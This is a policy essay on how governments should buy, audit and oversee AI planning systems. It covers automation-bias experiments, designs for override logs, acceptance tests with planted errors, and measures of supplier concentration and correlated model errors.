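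It is unclear how many waivers the board has granted or whether any concerned a planning system. The department could keep its speed and answer much of the criticism if each waiver named the skipped test, limited the system's use in the meantime, and expired after, say, 90 days unless somebody had done the test. Congress could receive the list of waivers in secret. The board can't waive statutes, so laws requiring operational tests of major weapons programmes still apply, but they would seldom cover a planning tool bought as a prototype or a subscription.

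### Secrets, and who is qualified to look

Planning systems need an independent check, even though military planners have good reason to hide where they might build depots and suppliers have good reason to hide methods that rivals could copy. An auditor doesn't need to publish what she sees and often doesn't need to see everything. She can run test cases without the source code. To find out why the port vanished, she needs the configuration file and the log of rejected sites. She needs access to the model's weights or training data for only a few questions, such as whether somebody has tampered with the model during training.

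Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they held back information because their answers might become public. A buyer could therefore ask for a short public description and a confidential file of test results and known failures. A reviewer could read the file but not copy it, and the contract would have to protect it as far as public-records law allows. If an integrator can't answer questions about a foundation model, the reviewer also needs to be able to question the model's developer.

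Independent reviewers with security clearance could handle military secrets. Britain tried a version of this with telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-vetted staff examined its products, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw the work. Huawei paid for the centre, but the reviewers reported serious faults in the company's engineering. They also had trouble confirming that the code they inspected was the code running in British networks, and by 2019 the board said it could offer only limited assurance. A reviewer of the depot model would have the same trouble confirming which version was running after each update. The contract should require a digital fingerprint of each version, so the reviewer can check that the ministry is running the one she tested.

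Skilled auditors may be harder to find than secure rooms. The Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that about half of the digital and data roles advertised in civil service campaigns the previous year had gone unfilled. Auditors of planning models need to understand statistics, software and the field the model is used in. For military systems they also need security clearance, which can take months. Few ministries could keep a team of these auditors busy all year.

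Several departments could share one audit team. A dozen specialists inside a national audit office might examine the most important systems each year and borrow a grid engineer or a retired logistics officer for each job. The audit office already has legal access to much government information, and it reports to the legislature instead of the minister who bought the system. Suppliers could help fund the audits through a fixed fee, provided they don't choose the auditor or the questions. University researchers could test unclassified versions, and some could get security clearance in advance so they are available in a crisis.

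The results of a secret audit still have to reach someone who can act on them. The full findings could go to the minister and a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The public could learn which system and version the team tested, how many independent cases it ran, and whether the ministry has fixed the failures the team found.

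## Keeping officials able to judge and overrule a recommendation

Even a model that passes its audit will sometimes recommend a bad plan, so the ministry needs an official who can notice the problem and refuse the plan. The usual safeguard, having a person approve every recommendation, does not guarantee this, because that person may not have time to read the plan, anything to compare it with, or the freedom to reject it.

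### Why officials approve plans they doubt

Suppose the depot ministry's software also recommends supply movements, and a committee meets for five hours each week to approve 60 of them, which leaves five minutes for each. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to decide properly. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). Even with more time, the committee could only approve the recommended plan or delay if nobody had prepared a second one.

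Officials may also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. Say that an official who approves a wrong recommendation gets one unit of blame, because she can point to the software, while one who overrules a right recommendation gets *B* units. If she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability *q*, overruling it protects her only when

*q* > *B* ÷ (1 + *B*)

When *B* is 4, overruling a plan is in the official's personal interest only if she is more than 80% sure the plan is wrong. If approving a bad plan and overruling a good one would harm the country equally, she should overrule whenever she is more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 80%, she has a personal reason to approve a plan she thinks is probably wrong.

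### Experiments with aircraft, teachers and mammograms

The largest experiment on national security judgements used a much simpler task than siting a depot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds, with ten seconds or less in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right.

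People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The advice was often right, however, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The figure for those with the most background is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People skilled enough at the task to get every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

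*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores. The adjustment matters because cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52%, barely better than chance.

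Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the researchers appear to have counted nearly every easy round with AI advice, including those in which people were already right and had nothing to change.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the description in the experiment had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on a claim they couldn't check. An officer who reads "extensively tested" in a supplier's brochure is in the same position unless someone independent has tested the system. It is also unclear whether training explains the cadets'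 better results, partly because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

People have died both when operators trusted a machine too much and when they trusted it too little. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents, after errors in their automated identification systems and a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

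Experiments in the Netherlands came closer to ordinary public administration. Participants assessed teachers using performance predictions that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human expert. Participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three samples, which comprised 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. In the second sample, they followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent national scandal over benefits had made them more alert to discrimination by algorithms.

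The Dutch finding shows that people did not trust a machine more than a person, but they could still have trusted both too much, so it conflicts less with the other evidence than it seems to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

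Radiologists deferred far more than the cadets did. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

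When people saw the advice may explain part of the difference. The people identifying aircraft committed to an answer before they got any advice, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. But the tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the timing mattered.

Another mammography study tested what happens when software fails to point something out, as with the missing port. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that a list of options can discourage people from looking beyond it.

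### Language models and the cost of checking

Trials of people taking advice from language models have mostly involved doctors. No comparable trial with planning officials or military officers appears to have been published. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the doctors must have ignored or missed much of its good advice.

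In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received a language model's suggestions for six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not prevent this harm, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

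Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. A doctor can look again at a spot that the software has marked on a scan, but to check a diagnosis she has to do much of the reasoning needed to make one herself. Checking a ranking of depots is more like checking a diagnosis. If the hypothesis is right, officials may find it hard to benefit even from a planning model that is usually better than they are, because they can't tell when it is wrong.

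### Whether staff lose their skills

A 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland is the best-known evidence that AI can erode people's skills. Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

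A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who used an AI tool and then had it taken away. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the tool's use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2% after they lost it. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before-and-after difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Experienced doctors may still have lost some skill, since the margin of error for their before-and-after comparison runs from 24% lower odds of finding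 a polyp to 12% higher.

The two studies also measured skill at different times, the Polish one while doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian one after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish results are more relevant to a ministry, whose staff would be using the planning system until it failed.

Neither study applies closely to planning staff. An endoscopist with an AI tool still performs the whole examination, often hundreds of times a year. A planner who only reviews rankings has stopped doing the work, and a ministry may site a depot only once in several years, so the loss of skill could be greater. But a planner can spend a week with old files and experienced colleagues, while an endoscopist may see a polyp for only seconds. A ministry can also lose its ability to plan without anyone's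 skills declining, as happened when the siting analysts retired. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), based on fieldwork with child-welfare caseworkers, found that relying too much on algorithms can damage officials' discretion, but that algorithms can support it if the agency provides suitable resources, training and rules.

### Green's objection to human oversight

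Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them and found two flaws. People are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person in charge. In the depot case, the supplier and the minister could both avoid answering for the missing port. The supplier could say that its ranking was only advice, and the minister could say that she had relied on the best software available, and both might be telling the truth.

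Some laws give agencies a reason to add a reviewer who nearly always accepts the system's recommendation. European data-protection law, for example, restricts important decisions about individuals that rest "solely" on automated processing. Regulators say the reviewer's involvement has to be meaningful, but that is hard to establish from a signature.

Green would first require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

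The best reply to Green comes from a child-maltreatment hotline in the United States, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow these, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could also compare the score with the call itself and other records. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* also found, from interviews with front-line officials, that most combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement, some ignored the tools, and few simply deferred to them. The hotline evidence is stronger because it shows what staff did, and people may overstate their independence in an interview.

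Planning also differs from many of the decisions that worry Green, such as those about one person's benefits or bail. A ministry makes far fewer strategic choices and can give officials weeks to consider each. But it may take years to learn whether a choice was good, so officials get little practice in spotting errors. The public would struggle to review and approve a secret military system, but a legislative committee with security clearance could review it instead.

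A sepsis warning system in American hospitals supports Green's view that institutions must do some of the oversight. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so even a careful doctor could not have worked out those rates, which required adding up results across many patients. Green's conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, but he is right to demand evidence from each agency, and a ministry can collect it.

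### A first judgement and several plans

A ministry can follow the same order as the aircraft experiments. Before opening the software's ranking, an official records which site she would choose, how sure she is and what would change her mind. Nobody could plan a national grid this way, but an official can write down which regions she expects to need new lines and roughly what they should cost. She then knows to ask about any large differences in the software's plan.

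Recording a judgement before seeing the system's ranking takes time and may make people stubborn. The paper on the GPT-4 trial suggests that some doctors clung to their first impressions and dismissed correct advice, although the trial didn't test this. The ministry could therefore reserve the practice for strategic choices at first. It could also run exercises in which half the staff record a judgement first and half see the ranking immediately, and compare how many errors each group makes.

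The software should then show several plans, including some that cost almost the same as the best one, and explain why it excluded each of the others. At least one plan should come from staff who haven't seen the ranking, because seeing three plans on a screen may discourage officials from looking for a fourth, just as the readers overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Officials should also note which plans they seriously considered, because they have no more choice than before if the software regularly puts two hopeless plans beside the one it recommends.

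### What an override log must contain

Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations in a year and officials overrule 2 of them. A later review finds that 20 of the 200 were wrong. The override rate of 1% would look the same in three very different offices:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong ones overruled | 2 | 0 | 2 |
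| Wrong ones approved | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Good ones overruled | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Office A's officials were right both times they intervened, but they let 18 bad plans through. Office B's officials made matters worse, and Office C's made no mistakes. A higher override rate wouldn't prove that officials were more careful. Officials who overruled 20 recommendations at random would, on average, stop 2 bad plans and reject 18 good ones.

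A record of first judgements helps to explain why Office A approved so many bad plans. Imagine that it shows the following:

| | Official first agreed | Official first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 180 good recommendations | 140 | 40 |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 6 | 14 |

Officials first disagreed with 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations but overruled only 2, so they dropped a sound objection 12 times. More time or less fear of blame might have helped them stand by those objections. They saw nothing wrong with the other 6, and probably needed better information or training to spot the errors.

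Still, officials were usually right to give way. If they had insisted on every first judgement, they would have rejected 40 good recommendations to avoid 14 bad ones. Their disagreement was more useful as a sign that a recommendation needed checking. Of the 54 recommendations they first disagreed with, 26% were wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. A second reviewer who checked only those 54 would see 14 of the 20 errors.

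To make such an analysis possible, the log needs to contain, for each recommendation:

1. the official's first judgement and the time she recorded it
2. the model's version and settings, the plans it showed and the options it excluded
3. the final decision, who made it and how long she had
4. her reasons, whether she approved or overruled
5. the later reviewer's verdict.

If officials had to give reasons only when they overruled a recommendation, approving it would be the easier choice. A medical-ethics article that Sánchez cites recommends that doctors be able to justify their decision whether they accept or reject AI advice, with reasons other than the fact that the system gave it.

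The reviewers should see only what officials knew at the time, and should not know which recommendations the officials approved. Otherwise the reviewers may mistake bad luck for bad judgement. They can review a random sample instead of every decision. A sample of 50 of Office A's 198 approvals would contain four or five of the 18 errors on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. The ministry should not use the log to punish honest mistakes, because officials would soon learn to record as their first judgement whatever they expected the software to recommend.

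### A second model and exercises without the first

A small team with its own model can give officials something to compare the software's recommendations with. Three analysts at £100,000 a year each would add less than half a per cent to the cost of an £80m-a-year agreement like the Ministry of Defence's with Palantir. Their model can be much cruder than the supplier's, provided it can produce a workable plan and help the team spot odd rankings. It should run on computers that don't depend on the supplier or its cloud. The team also needs to question any inputs the two models share.

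To test whether its staff could manage without the software, the ministry can switch it off for one team without warning and ask for a plan by the usual deadline, while a second team does the same task with the software. Reviewers then compare the plans without knowing which team wrote which. The ministry should run the first exercise before the system goes live, to get a baseline, and repeat it perhaps twice a year. If the unaided team fails because field units send data only in the supplier's format, the ministry has to fix the data, since retraining the planners won't help. If the unaided team needs two extra days, that may be acceptable for choosing a depot but not for supplying troops under attack.

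The organisers can test whether staff notice when the software is wrong by planting faulty recommendations in an exercise, as the researchers did with the AI-trained doctors. Switching the software off doesn't test this. Airports similarly test their staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. These tests matter even more when the software is accurate. A 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

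Because the organisers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that officials caught, which they couldn't do from the override rate alone. If officials catch 6 out of 20, the ministry learns that their approval is weak protection against errors, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. By repeating the exercise, the ministry would narrow that range and produce the evidence that Green wants from agencies.

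### What to put in the tender

Much of this depends on features that the supplier has to build, so the ministry should ask for them in the tender. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that public buyers rarely turn principles such as human oversight into concrete requirements, which leaves suppliers to decide how people will work with the system. They propose requirements on explanation, human control, users' skills and workload, record-keeping, and changes in the system's behaviour. They also warn that staff may be unable to use an override button because the screen is badly designed or they have too little time.

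Their paper is conceptual and includes no count of tenders, so it is unclear how many now require an override function or a log, let alone a record of first judgements.

Abbasi and colleagues give a sample clause for a case-handling system, which requires that an operator be able to override every recommendation and that the system log both the recommendation and the final decision. In Office A, that log would show 198 approvals and 2 overrides, but not the 12 sound objections that officials dropped. A ministry could extend the clause to make the software hide its ranking until the official has entered a first judgement, store the official's reasons and the excluded options, and export the log in a form the ministry can analyse itself. The supplier should also have to support exercises with the system switched off and exercises with planted errors, which the paper doesn't discuss.

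Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing such requirements with representative users before accepting the system. The depot ministry could give its own planners 40 cases with realistic deadlines, 10 of them with faulty recommendations, and agree a pass mark with the supplier beforehand. If the planners approved 8 of the 10 faulty recommendations, the ministry could withhold acceptance until the supplier improved the screens or the ministry allowed more time for each decision, and then repeat the test with new cases.

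## Measuring dependence across the whole of government

Suppose the depot ministry's planners pass their acceptance test, and a grid operator and a health ministry buy just as carefully from two other suppliers. Although each contract is sound, all three products may send their queries to the same foundation model in the same company's data centres. Nobody would have noticed, because each buyer was responsible for only one contract.

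Careful buyers tend to end up with the same few companies because the market leader already has its security approvals, staff know its products, and other departments use them. *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in*, a consultant's opinion piece in TechRadar, argues that each purchase of Microsoft's cloud looked like low-risk value for money, but that together the purchases entrenched one supplier. It cites the Competition and Markets Authority's findings that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each have 30–40% of the British cloud market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year.

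In May 2026 an MP asked the British government whether it would reduce the public sector's reliance on large technology companies. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that departments were responsible for their own contracting, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). A department can judge the risk to its own work, but it can't see how many other departments would be disrupted at the same time if a supplier failed.

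### An index for each layer

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A single supplier gives a score of 1, and *n* equal suppliers give 1 ÷ *n*. Suppose a government has ten planning contracts of equal size, spread evenly over five integrators, four of which build on the same foundation model.

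| Layer | Shares of the ten contracts | Index | Contracts that the largest supplier's failure would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 20% each for five companies | 0.20 | 2 |
| Cloud | 60% and 40% | 0.52 | 6 |
| Foundation model | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 8 |
| Country whose law binds the cloud company | 100% | 1.00 | 10 |

The index is also the chance that two contracts drawn at random share a supplier (the same contract can be drawn twice). Its inverse is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same concentration. The government in the example has five integrators but only the equivalent of about one and a half foundation models. An official who counted the names on the contracts would see only the integrators in the top row and miss the concentration in foundation models.

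American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, so even the integrators in the example exceed that threshold. The threshold is a guide to which mergers might raise prices, but it is of little use for judging how many services a government could safely lose at once.

The result also depends on how officials weight the contracts. The NHS data platform contract is reportedly worth £330m over seven years, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*, and the Ministry of Defence's agreement £240.6m over three. Together they average about £127m a year, or 0.5% of the £26bn the British public sector spends on digital technology each year. An index weighted by spending would therefore give Palantir very little weight, although both of its contracts support important decisions. Spending is the right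 weight for judging a supplier's bargaining power, but to judge the consequences of a failure, officials should count the strategic choices each system supports and note how long replacing it would take.

Britain's cloud layer is easier to estimate. The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) quotes Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, as saying that AWS and Microsoft supply as much as 80% of the government's cloud services. If they have 40% each, the index is between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on how many companies share the rest. Both are American, so the index by country is at least 0.64. The US Cloud Act, which Onwurah calls a legal "kill switch", mainly concerns the disclosure of data. An order to cut off a service would more likely rest on sanctions or export controls. Either kind of order could apply to both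 companies, so a department that used one as a backup for the other would be protected against a technical fault but not against a US order.

A technical fault at a supplier can also interrupt government services on another continent. On 20 October 2025 AWS's automated system for managing internet addresses left a blank entry for a central database service in northern Virginia. Thousands of websites and apps failed, some for much of the day, and customers of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, had trouble using its online services. Five months later HMRC awarded AWS a ten-year contract. Computer Weekly's *Flaws in government procurement show in HMRC £473m AWS award* reported that AWS was the only bidder and that the notice had invited "hyperscalers only", meaning the largest cloud companies. The outage doesn't prove that the award was a mistake, since HMRC's own data centres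 might fail more often. The outage affected tax services rather than strategic planning, and there is no well-documented case of a shared supplier's failure stopping the planning systems of several governments or departments at once.

### Why a better tool can give worse results

Concentration can do harm even when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can be more accurate than each user's own judgement and still leave the users worse off as a group. They modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

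In a planning version, two agencies might each need to lease a warehouse. Three are available, and only one is sound. An agency's own staff rank the sound warehouse first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A supplier's tool ranks it first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table shows an agency's chance of getting the sound warehouse.

| | Other agency uses its own staff | Other agency uses the tool |
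|---|---|---|
| This agency uses its own staff | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| This agency uses the tool | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each agency does better with the tool, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of getting the sound warehouse, compared with 44% if neither had bought the tool, and the chance that either of them gets it falls from 88% to 85%. When the tool wrongly ranks a bad warehouse first, the agency that chooses second has only the same faulty list, whereas its own staff would have taken a fresh look. The chance that either agency gets the sound warehouse is highest, at 91%, when only one uses the tool, but neither has a reason to be the one that goes without.

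The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list must on average be better than the second. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that under these conditions there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms adopt the better algorithm and end up worse off. A much more accurate tool would still help everyone. If the tool in the warehouse example ranked the sound building first 90% of the time, both agencies should buy it.

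The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves open whether this holds in other models. For governments, the theorem matters when several bodies compete for the same scarce resource, such as ships, warehouses or spare parts in a crisis. It doesn't apply to a single minister choosing a depot site. Nobody has tested it on public planning bodies.

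### Repeated failures from shared parts

Shared parts can also make separate systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would be expected to fail 1%. If they actually both fail 4%, the ratio is 4.

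Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to have higher ratios. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Much depended on how developers adapted the model, with more repeated failures when they trained only a thin final layer than when they retrained the whole model for the task.

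The finding on data is more useful to a planning ministry. The vaccine system Tiberius used a census survey that could undercount tribal communities. If a hospital model and a transport model used the same survey, those communities could receive too few doses, beds and buses, even if three unrelated companies had written the software. A government that tracks only suppliers would miss this, so it also needs to track the main datasets.

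### How often different models make the same mistake

Hiring several suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection.

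Some of this agreement comes from the tests themselves. Question writers include tempting wrong answers, and when an answer key is wrong, every accurate model will seem to share an error. Even so, a buyer who replaces one leading model with another should expect some of the same mistakes.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer screened applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% if the employers' decisions had been unrelated. The 20% isn't all error, because the weakest applicants for the job should have been rejected by every employer.

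Forecasting is closer to planning. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about events to three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. To see what this means for a ministry that averages several models' forecasts, let the variance of each model's error be 1 and the correlation between any two be *r*. With *n* equally good models, the variance of the average is

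*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

The ministry has paid for three models with a correlation of 0.77, which reduces the variance by 15% compared with using one model. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. Adding more models at 0.77 could never reduce the variance by more than 23%.

But 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, which is 0 or 1, from the forecast. If two forecasters working independently answered 50% to every question, their errors would correlate perfectly, because the errors would depend only on the outcomes. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 found among human forecasters in other research, but a fairer comparison would be with individual people answering the same 568 questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that conclusions about monoculture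 can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people on Metaculus, the forecasting website that supplied the questions, and found none. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them. Planning staff with less forecasting practice might be easier to influence.

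To measure dependence directly, a government could give 50 old planning cases to products from several suppliers, have experienced planners list the options worth considering in each case, and count how often the products omitted the same good option. If two products each missed 20% of good options independently, they would both miss the same option 4% of the time. If that figure were 15%, the second product would be a poor check on the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends auditing how models behave, because counting providers can overstate the models' diversity. No published study seems to have run such a test on planning products. The existing evidence covers exam questions, CVs and yes-or-no forecasts, mostly with models that suppliers have since replaced.

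Buyers can't assume that the market will supply different models. Equally accurate models can disagree about particular cases, but according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often doesn't produce such disagreement unless developers aim for it. A contract for a second model could therefore limit how much its errors overlap with the first model's.

### The Commons committee and the missing figures

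In *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined Britain's dependence on a few suppliers, naming Microsoft, AWS and Palantir. It thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with its position. It considered Palantir the most worrying case and called the company's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness". Rowe's *MPs warn reliance on Palantir creates 'unacceptable point of weakness' in UK* quotes the committee as saying that this view did not come from ideology or doubts about the quality of Palantir's products.

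The committee also found that nobody could say precisely how large the dependence was. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told MPs that public spending on digital technology was "not particularly comprehensively mapped". Mapping it had taken officials so long that they stopped doing it every year. News reports about the committee's work also give different figures. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* puts government spending on the cloud at about £10bn a year, while The Straits Times attributes an estimate of about £1bn to the committee. The two figures may count different things, but an official calculating the index would not know which to use.

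The problem predates the current government. IT Brew's *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government, report warns* (2024) described an internal Cabinet Office paper that listed "risk concentration" among the dangers of how departments were buying cloud services.

The committee's main recommendations on suppliers, as UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) and Computer Weekly report them, were that the government should:

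- write a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using more suppliers and quarterly reports on progress
- include each company's contracts, break clauses and licensing terms in a planned dashboard of cloud spending
- reserve a minimum share of technology budgets for British start-ups and smaller firms
- make public bodies prefer open-source software
- use the 2027 break clause in Palantir's NHS contract and publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026
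- explain why the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir its agreement without a competition.

The committee announced the government's response on 22 October in UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government agreed to write a strategy on lock-in, with more internal expertise and use of open standards. It neither promised to use the break clause nor ruled it out. It said its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital spending, and that it would consider improvements "over time".

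The last answer makes the promise of a strategy less convincing, because a government can't set a sensible target for using more suppliers until it knows how much of its work each one has now. It could start by recording the suppliers of a few dozen important systems by hand, without waiting for new accounting software. It is also unclear who is responsible, because the government has abolished the department that was leading its digital reforms.

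Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly he would be surprised if ministers adopted more than a handful of the recommendations soon. In *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, he argues that MPs are looking at the wrong company and that Microsoft, whose software is on every civil servant's desktop, is the bigger concern. The two companies pose different risks. A failure of Microsoft's services would stop far more officials from working than a failure of Palantir's, but Palantir's software is closer to the decisions that set priorities in hospitals and the armed forces.

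### What each remedy would cost

Governments can respond to concentration in several ways, and most of them make something else worse.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register by layer | Show which systems share a model, cloud or dataset | Staff time, and a useful map for an attacker |
| Spending dashboard | Show which suppliers have bargaining power | Misses cheap systems that support large decisions |
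| Cap on one supplier's share | Limit how far one failure can spread | May force some offices to use a worse product |
| Several suppliers | Keep an alternative in working order | Duplicate training, testing and integration |
| Open standards | Make it easier to move data and applications | Slow to agree, and hard to enforce |
| Publicly owned systems | Give the state control of the code and the timetable | Needs engineers whom governments struggle to hire |
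| Rules for critical suppliers | Require resilience tests and reports of incidents | Compliance costs that favour large companies |
| Preference for domestic or European suppliers | Reduce exposure to foreign orders | Less choice, and perhaps higher prices |

The register is the cheapest remedy and should come first, because the others depend on what it shows. Each entry would name the integrator, data platform, foundation model, cloud company and main datasets, the decision the system supports, and the time needed to replace each part. When President Trump banned Anthropic's products, the American health department had to ask its staff what depended on Claude, which it could have looked up in a register. Contracts would have to require integrators to report changes, since an integrator could otherwise switch models without telling the buyer. The complete register would have to be secret,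 but a government could publish the index for each layer.

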